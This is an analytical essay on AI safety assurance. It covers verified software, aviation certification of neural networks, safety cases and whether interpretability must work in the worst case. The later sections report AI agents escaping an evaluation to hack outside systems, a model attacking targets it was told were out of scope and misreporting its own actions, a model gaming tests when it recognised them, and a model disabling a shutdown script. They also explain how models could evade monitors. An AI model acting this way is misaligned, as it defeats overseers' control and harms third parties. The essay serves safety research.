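CompCert did much better than the other compilers. The researchers found wrong translations in an early version, but those came from a part that Leroy's team hadn't verified. In another case, the formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, so CompCert produced an instruction that doesn't exist, which the next tool in the chain rejected. In the verified middle of the compiler, they found none of the errors that they had found in all the others. They then tested a newer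 version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

The second example is *seL4*, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification requires on every input. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing to memory outside a permitted area. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof and its tools took about 20.

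The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler on some processors by checking its output directly. Other proofs showed that one program cannot read another's data, but they don't cover what a program might learn by timing its own operations. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, use such timing to learn other programs' data on modern processors.

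Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems in 2017. These systems run on several computers at once and have to agree on shared data even when messages arrive late or not at all. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results:

- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
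- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no errors in the verified protocols, though distributed protocols are very hard to get right. This supports the value of proof. The errors it did find were in the assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. Auditors therefore know where to look, and ordinary testing is still worthwhile.

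### What carries over to neural networks

All these methods depend on things that neural networks mostly lack. CompCert's specification consists of the rules of two programming languages, whereas nobody can yet write a specification for a safe chatbot. Aircraft engineers know how often a valve or sensor fails, but a neuron doesn't fail in the same sense, and no table lists how often a group of neurons produces a dangerous answer.

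Engineers also design these systems so that others can analyse them. The seL4 team avoided features of C that are hard to reason about and limited where the kernel could be interrupted, to make the proof easier. Training a neural network by gradient descent does not favour networks that are easier to analyse.

The failure rates also cover only accidents, not sabotage. A saboteur could cause two rare failures at the same moment. Aviation and nuclear power deal with sabotage mainly through separate security measures. A deceptive AI model would be more like a saboteur than a part that fails by accident.

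In other respects, neural networks are easier to study than a physical plant. Developers can pause a model, copy it and repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible with a reactor during a meltdown. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a test of one applies to all of them, whereas two valves from the same factory may differ. This makes experiments on neural networks unusually precise, but developers still need another way to choose which experiments to run.

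### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have already had to apply their methods to neural networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that engineers normally derive each detailed requirement from a more general one. They cannot do this for a trained network, because nobody can trace its thousands of weights back to a requirement. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify how the network could misbehave. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

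The coverage rule helps reveal unexplained code in ordinary software because the tests miss it, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden function in a neural network in the same way. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

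According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially exclude learned components from the most critical functions (Levels A and B), and will accept only neural networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples.

The FAA is handling neural networks case by case. The first method of compliance it has agreed in this way is for a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation.

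A joint European and American standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, will at first cover only Levels C and D because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A or B. The first release was due in mid-2026, but the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body developing it, still lists it as under development.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the committee's draft's emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the finished network, for example by measuring its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the training data cover the inputs it may receive. The concern seems justified. A careful process provides a lot of evidence about code that engineers wrote line by line, but two training runs that follow the same process can produce networks that work differently inside.

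Europe is further along in drafting rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that this proposal encourages controlled experiments in lower-risk areas and that a second would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and suggested that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

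Researchers are beginning to consider Level A. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system in which neural networks use camera images to help keep an aircraft on the centre line after landing. The FAA sponsored the work, but it isn't FAA policy. The researchers organise their argument around three properties:

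- *Intent* means that the stated behaviour is what people actually want.
- *Correctness* means that the system behaves as stated in foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the stated behaviour does no unacceptable harm.

Innocuity is the hardest of the three properties to show for a neural network because it is a claim about every part of the system, like the claim that a model contains no test detector. Paul and colleagues say that existing standards may not be adequate for AI and that their own approach needs further work.

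Another option is to limit what an unexplained component can do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines run-time assurance, in which a simpler monitor checks a complex component and can hand control to a trusted backup. If engineers can verify the monitor and the backup, they need to understand less about the complex component. This works best when the monitor can detect danger in time and the backup is always safe, as when an autopilot must keep an aircraft above a certain height. A safe backup is much harder to define for a model that gives advice or writes code. The same report concludes that aviation still needs significant advances in assurance and certification before it can use machine learning in safety-critical systems.

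### Safety cases

Regulators could also let developers choose their own evidence if they explain how it supports the conclusion. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify the hazards and argue that it controls them, instead of only following a list of rules.

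A safety case can still contain a poor argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that it had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. The team that prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. A safety case does at least put the argument in writing, so critics can challenge a particular step.

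In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future AI model. In the scenario, developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or sabotage their tests. The evidence in the sketches is hypothetical, and the company presented them as a way to guide research. One relies on interpretability and would work as follows:

1. Developers run a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, on every layer of the model, and look for features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans.
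2. They identify features of high concern, which should almost never become active in harmless conversations.
3. They monitor these features whenever the model is in use, and end the session if one becomes active. If this happens more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.
4. They never use the features in training, so that training has no reason to hide them.

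To check for sandbagging, developers would give the model the same test twice, telling it once that it is being tested and once that nobody is monitoring it. Each time, they would adjust the features related to truth so that the model believes what it was told. If it does no better when it believes nobody is monitoring it, it probably isn't underperforming on purpose.

Most of the sketch is about whether to trust the tool. Developers would first try it on three models they had deliberately made dangerous. The features would have to become active whenever one of these models misbehaved, and switching the features off would have to stop the misbehaviour. This would be strong evidence about those three models, but three is a tiny sample. Even if the tool succeeded on all three, it could still miss up to 63 per cent of such models, at 95 per cent confidence.

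The autoencoder might also have no feature for the relevant concept. Anthropic addresses this by measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many the autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If planting a backdoor takes 250 examples and learning the feature takes ten, a random tenth of the training data would contain about 25 of the backdoor examples, which should be enough for the autoencoder to learn the feature. This assumes that a natural problem needs at least as many examples as a deliberate backdoor. The assumption is plausible for a single narrow behaviour, but a general tendency that comes from many different examples may not produce one recognisable feature.

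Finally, a red team that knows the whole procedure would try to build a dangerous model that gets past it. Anthropic says that the case ultimately rests on this game, and that it isn't clear what should count as a win. If the red team wins once, and the developers then fix the problem and win every later round, the developers may only have adapted to that team's models.

Anthropic concluded that none of its sketches fully succeeds. A feature for harmful intent might become active when the model writes about Voldemort, and long conversations might change how the model represents its plans. Anthropic also thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and hopes instead for a checkable argument that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

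Later evidence has been less favourable than the sketch, which assumed that the auditors catch every dangerous model and that the model does no better when it believes nobody is watching. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game did much worse. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when Anthropic suppressed its representation of being tested.

Later safety cases have relied more on evidence other than interpretability. The institute's researchers published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch in 2025 for arguing that monitoring would stop a model even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk and its 2026 risk report make arguments about existing models, based on tests of behaviour, limits on what the models can do and experience with earlier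 models, with interpretability as supporting evidence. No developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on interpretability as much as the 2024 sketch did.

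## Does safety require worst-case transparency? The argument premise by premise

Anthropic's 2024 sketch relied on interpretability because, in its scenario, developers could fully trust neither the model nor their tests of it. A more general argument holds that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful model will end up in that position. It has four premises:

1. Some failures do so much harm that even one is unacceptable.
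2. These failures may occur only in cases that testing doesn't include.
3. A transparency tool that researchers have validated on typical cases gives no assurance about the untested ones.
4. No other safeguard covers the gap.

If all four premises are true, developers of powerful models need transparency tools that work in the worst case. Christiano, Hubinger and the Alignment Research Center have each defended parts of this argument. The argument doesn't show that such tools are possible. Someone who accepts the premises but expects research on them to fail should conclude that nobody ought to build powerful models.

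### When one failure is too many

The best support for the first premise is that some harm can't be undone. Developers can retrain a model that gave bad advice, but if the model helped someone release a virus, retraining it won't stop the virus from spreading.

One objection is that every technology carries some risk, so a rule against even one failure would forbid everything. But the premise doesn't need a risk of zero. Suppose that a service handles a billion queries a day, and that its developer will accept a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. The highest acceptable failure rate per query is then about

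0.01 / (365 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴

By the rule of three, showing this would take about 110 trillion trials without a failure, or 300 years of the service's traffic. Testing therefore can't provide the assurance that even someone who tolerates a fair amount of risk would want.

A better objection is that a single output rarely causes a disaster, because most catastrophes would take many steps and people could intervene at any of them. Events in 2026 gave this objection mixed support. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. An attack like the one on Hugging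 Face takes many steps, and nobody interrupted it in time, but none of these incidents is known to have done irreversible damage.

The premise is therefore true of some uses of AI and false of others. A single failure might be unacceptable in a model that can run code on thousands of machines, depending on what those machines control, but not in a model that recommends films.

### Accidental rarity and a model that waits

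Testing can miss a failure because the input that triggers it is rare or because the model detects the test and behaves differently, and these two causes have very different consequences.

If the failure is rare by accident, developers can get some idea of its rate in use from the rule of three and near misses, as long as the inputs in tests and in use come from the same distribution. If each failure does limited harm, they can also learn from the first few. But if the model behaves well only until it detects an opportunity to misbehave, developers can learn almost nothing about its failure rate in use from its failure rate in tests. Christiano illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they are given, but perhaps only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would act very differently if they saw an opportunity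 to escape.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes a real case in which a model affected its own test results. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a pattern associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

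Even imperfect recognition can hide a lot. Suppose that a model misbehaves 8 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and fails to recognise only one test in 1,000. The measured rate would be

0.08 × 0.001 = 0.00008

or less than one failure in 10,000 tests.

The Sonnet result needs some caution. Changing a model's activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty to check that the change in behaviour comes from the model no longer suspecting a test. The result also shows only that recognising a test can change the outcome. A model waiting to do harm would need this ability, but the result doesn't show that Sonnet was waiting to do harm.

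People disagree about how likely such a model is. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. He added that some people find the theoretical arguments for these behaviours thoroughly compelling and others find the arguments laughable, and that he could sympathise with both reactions.

By September 2026, there was more evidence of ordinary dishonesty, some of it from tests that caught the problem before release. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before continuing with a task. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less likely to give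 up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

This is a clear success for testing, but the problems were common enough for testers to measure the difference between two models. A failure that occurs once in a billion queries, or only when the model assigns a very high probability to being unobserved, would not have shown up in such a comparison. We also hear about the models that tests block, but not about any that pass with a hidden problem, so the public record probably makes tests look better than they are.

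The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it did so after evaluators had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. The tests didn't include OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute noted that the model's awareness of the simulation might have influenced its behaviour.

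This awareness could make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet behaved better when it suspected a test, but Astra sometimes justified an attack as harmless. A model that knows its targets are simulated might attack them more readily than real ones. Testers therefore cannot correct for this awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

The Hugging Face attack supports the premise in an unexpected way, because the failure happened during a test. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the agents escaped the evaluation and reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. In a later incident, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot. The designers of both the test and training environments had overlooked these openings.

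In both incidents, the agents seem to have been pursuing the task they had been given, so neither is evidence of a model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. But the incidents undermine the idea that developers can safely discover every problem before release and then decide what to do. Many of the publicly known cases involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release, so stricter release decisions would not have prevented those cases.

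### What a clean result is worth

The third premise depends on the fact that an imperfect tool can show that a model has a problem but not that it has none. If a probe indicates that a model is lying, researchers can check by changing the prompt, looking at what the model did, or testing what happens when they suppress the activations involved. They can often identify a false alarm this way, though it wastes their time, whereas they have nothing to investigate if the probe finds no problem.

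Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks this is one of the main reasons interpretability won't be highly reliable. He is fairly optimistic about using it to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we learn little when it fails to. To rule out a mechanism for deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and it is unclear whether that is 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent. He suspects that models contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits alongside their tidier mechanisms. He guesses that deception is one of the tidier mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

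The asymmetry applies much less to claims about a single incident than to claims about a whole model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of math problems on a computer that was about to shut down. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they changed the instructions to make clear that the shutdown did, the model always complied. They had cleared it of one specific suspicion by testing a prediction that could have failed, and they didn't need access to its internals to do so.

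"No assurance" is also too strong. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and that a tool detects 90 per cent of such problems and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound models. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a problem after a clean result is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2 per cent

The clean result lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent, which is a lot of assurance for one test. An alarm raises it to only 67 per cent, so it leaves more doubt than the clean result does. The asymmetry remains, however, because researchers can investigate the alarm until they are almost certain, but they can't reduce the remaining 1.2 per cent without a different kind of evidence.

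The answer also depends on what share of models have a problem. If half did, a model with a clean result would still have a 9.5 per cent chance of having a problem. Nobody knows the share for models more capable than today's, where it matters most.

All this assumes that the model cannot affect the result. Suppose instead that some problem models can reliably evade the tool, which still detects 90 per cent of the others.

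| Share of problem models that evade the tool | Problems detected | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.2% |
| Half | 45% | 6.0% |
| Nine-tenths | 9% | 9.6% |
| All | 0% | 10.5% |

In the last row, the clean result slightly raises the risk, because sound models sometimes set off the alarm and evasive ones never do.

Repeating the test may help very little. If every miss were independent, a second clean result would lower the risk from 1.2 to about 0.1 per cent. If half the problem models can evade the tool, a second clean result lowers the risk only from 6.0 to 5.9 per cent, because nearly all the problem models that passed the first time will pass again. An auditor who sees only clean results cannot tell which case applies. Testing the tool on planted problems doesn't resolve this, because the people who plant a problem also decide how well the model hides it.

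A clean scan may also fail to reassure because, even if it is accurate, the model could become deceptive once its circumstances change. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a hypothetical case in which developers train a model against every hint of deception they can find. If deceiving them would help the model achieve its aims, a model that is good at exploiting useful facts in general may end up exploiting that one. No single part of its reasoning would have to look deceptive, as in Smith and colleagues' chess comparison.

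One participant in the discussion of Nanda's argument suggested a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understand 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything that might be hidden in it. In principle this would work, and researchers would then have to test how well the reduced model performs instead of searching for hidden mechanisms. Another participant pointed out that existing explanations capture only about 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they cover. A reduced model built from such explanations would probably be useless, so developers who need a capable system would have to run the original.

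A weaker version of the premise still holds. A tool that works on typical cases gives real assurance about models that don't resist it, but much less about models that do. This version is enough for the argument if there is good reason to worry about models that resist.

### Three safeguards with the same blind spot

Developers can combine tests before release, probes on activations, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning, and limits on what the model can access, so they don't have to rely on any single tool. Nanda calls for a portfolio of this kind and compares it to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next may cover them.

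Suppose that each of three safeguards misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and that any one of them can stop an action. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 per cent, which is one dangerous action in 8,000. If they all miss the same 5 per cent, the second and third safeguards add nothing, and one action in 20 gets through.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose that all three safeguards miss the same 1 per cent of dangerous actions, and that their other misses are independent. The joint miss rate is then about 1 per cent, 80 times the rate under full independence. Nanda tentatively suggests that a highly reliable set of safeguards might have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three independent safeguards would easily meet that standard. Safeguards with a shared blind spot of 1 per cent would not, and as with common-cause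 failure in a reactor, adding more safeguards with the same blind spot would not help.

AI safeguards can easily share a weakness. Several may depend on the model writing its reasoning in readable language, and all of those would get worse if developers switched to models that reason in long lists of numbers. A monitor trained from the same base model as the system it watches may also accept the same bad arguments.

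The arrangement of the safeguards matters too. Checking every query with a large model would take too much compute for a service with a billion queries a day, so developers might first run a probe that takes little compute and send only the suspicious queries to the large model. Suppose that one query in a million is dangerous, and that the probe catches 95 per cent of those and raises a false alarm on one harmless query in 1,000. The large model then has to check about a million queries a day instead of a billion, but the 50 dangerous ones that the probe missed never reach it. If it misses 5 per cent of the remaining 950, the two stages together miss about 97 of the 1,000, or 9.75 per cent. In this arrangement the misses add up instead of multiplying, so the second stage reduces false alarms but not misses.

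These miss rates are also averages over some set of dangerous actions. An attacker, or a model that understands its safeguards, would try to choose actions that get past all of them. In the example with a 1 per cent blind spot, an adversary who knew where it was would succeed every time.

Supporters of the portfolio approach can reply that using different safeguards at least makes this choice harder. A model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning may still set off a probe, and a model that can evade the probe may still lack the permissions it needs. This seems right and explains why Nanda wants tools whose errors have different causes. A tool worse than the existing ones can still improve the portfolio if it fails in different cases.

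The most serious challenge to the fourth premise comes from safeguards that don't depend on knowing a model's aims. Researchers in *AI control* assume that a model may be trying to cause harm and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Some of their measures limit what the model can do, so they keep some value even if the model lies. An agent with no route to the internet, for example, cannot attack another company's servers, whatever its aims.

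The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents found gaps in restrictions meant to contain them, show how much depends on carrying this out properly. But a gap in a network restriction is an easier problem than a hidden aim. Engineers can state precisely what the restriction should do, look for violations, and fix the ones they find. In some cases they could prove that none remain. A worst-case guarantee about a network is still hard to get, but it is much closer to what people already know how to do than one about a model's intentions.

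Containment also makes a model less useful. If a developer gives an agent access to email, code and money so that it can do useful work, some harmful actions will use the same permissions as the useful ones. Limits on access can't block those harmful actions without also blocking useful work, so the developer again needs to know what the model is trying to do.

### What researchers hope interpretability can deliver

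Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive model can give people whatever answers they want, but that faking its internal processes is much harder. By 2025 he had changed his mind. He still accepted the criticisms of black-box methods, but he thought interpretability couldn't provide highly reliable safeguards either.

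He thinks neither approach is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) without a major breakthrough. He isn't very confident about this, because AI systems may soon do much of the research, and he cannot predict what they would find. Until there is a breakthrough, he sees three options: not building superintelligence, using less capable AI to find better methods, or going ahead with unreliable safeguards and accepting the risk.

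He is more hopeful about the systems that come first. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised him as believing that the most ambitious form of the research is probably dead.

Nanda's team has accordingly since given up on reverse-engineering whole models, and now chooses problems whose solutions it can test on existing models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its prediction that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. The features also did no better at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests than a much simpler method that used a single pair of contrasting prompts. The researchers who applied the simpler method had a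 very incomplete understanding of the model.

The team taking this pragmatic approach chooses aims that don't require complete or highly confident explanations, such as finding out why a model did something alarming. Its approach therefore doesn't refute the argument for worst-case transparency. If the argument is sound, the team's work is still useful but addresses a different problem.

A commenter on the team's post made a similar complaint, although mainly about other parts of the field. The commenter wrote that whole areas of AI safety research no longer even aim at something that could solve misalignment, and that from outside this looks like giving up. Another participant replied that most progress comes from partial improvements, which can greatly reduce the risk without anyone understanding intelligence from first principles. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the remaining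 cases are. If partial measures reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, they prevent most of the expected harm, but few people would call a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe safe.

Amodei is more optimistic. In the same essay where he set Anthropic's 2027 goal, he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. He compared it to an MRI scan that would ideally have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would treat the problems through training and then scan the model again.

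Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests, because neither predicts a worst-case guarantee. A scan with a high probability of finding problems is an average-case tool, and Amodei says that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, because every advance helps. The two disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability tools will become and how much of the safety effort should go into them.

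The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a tumour that looks smaller on a second scan has usually shrunk, while a model that looks better after training may only have become harder to interpret. Christiano has warned that repeated rounds of inspection and training may eliminate the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought that developers without great faith in their methods should treat the discovery of one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

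Amodei's estimate of five to ten years from 2025 means 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He described this as a race and proposed export controls on chips partly to gain a year or two.

Hubinger and the Alignment Research Center take the premises more literally than either of them. They think tools have to work even on a deceptive model, so they are looking for new ones. These would either follow a model through training or estimate its failures without an explanation that people can read. Neither programme has yet produced a tool that works on a large model, so anyone convinced by the argument has reason to support this research but not to rely on it.

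### Choosing a standard for each use

Critics can also say that the argument proves too much, because if safety required a guarantee with no exceptions, we would have to ground every aircraft. No other field provides such a guarantee. Aircraft certification covers single failures up to a stated severity, a reactor has to survive a list of accidents, and even the proof for the seL4 kernel assumes that the hardware works.

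Supporters could answer that these fields do require worst-case guarantees, but over limited sets. They could ask for the same in AI, with a guarantee that covers every case in a set S that somebody has to write down and defend. This makes the demand reasonable but much weaker, because the dangerous case may lie outside S. They could add that these methods deal with accidents, so their success is a poor guide to a model that might act like a saboteur.

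Both points seem correct, and they suggest that the standard should depend on what people want to use the tool for.

A tool can be wrong quite often and still be useful for debugging. An engineer who wants to know why a model makes a particular mistake can treat the tool's output as a hypothesis and test it, as the researchers did with Gemini and the shutdown script. The tool saves time if enough of its suggestions are right. It matters little if the tool misses something, because the engineer already knows there is a problem.

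Developers who rely on a monitor have to measure how often it misses a dangerous action and how often it raises a false alarm, both on real traffic and against people trying to get past it. They also need to know which failures it shares with the other safeguards, since adding a monitor with the same blind spots gives them a false sense of progress. An average-case claim is enough if each missed action does limited harm and somebody can notice and respond to it later.

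A release decision requires more, because it covers everything that users will do with the model. Developers could at least require a new model to be no worse than the one it replaces, a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain's statement that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful, but the standard can drift, since the models in a series could each be acceptable next to a predecessor with hidden problems that nobody had found. Developers should therefore also check how much the results change when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

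How much assurance a release needs depends on whether the company can reverse it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model within hours. If it publishes the weights, it cannot get them back, and a problem found a year later will still be in every copy.

The argument is strongest for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Wiblin mentions autonomous military equipment, and says that we can't tell which models, if any, people should trust with such authority. For these systems, a 1.2 per cent risk after a clean test result would be far too high, and the true risk could be close to what it was before the test. Average-case evidence cannot justify this trust, and neither can multiple safeguards unless somebody has shown that they don't fail together.

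That leaves two ways to justify it. Researchers could develop tools that stay accurate on models that try to evade them, and show this in blind trials against people who know how the tools work. Or developers could seek guarantees about what the surrounding system allows a model to do, instead of guarantees about the model's aims. The second is more practical now, but it rules out some of the uses people want most.

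A common compromise is to let the model work freely but require a person to approve any irreversible action. This approval doesn't depend on anyone having read the model's internals correctly. But the person usually has to rely on the model's own account of what it has done and is about to do, and GPT-6.1 Astra's accounts were less honest than its predecessor's.
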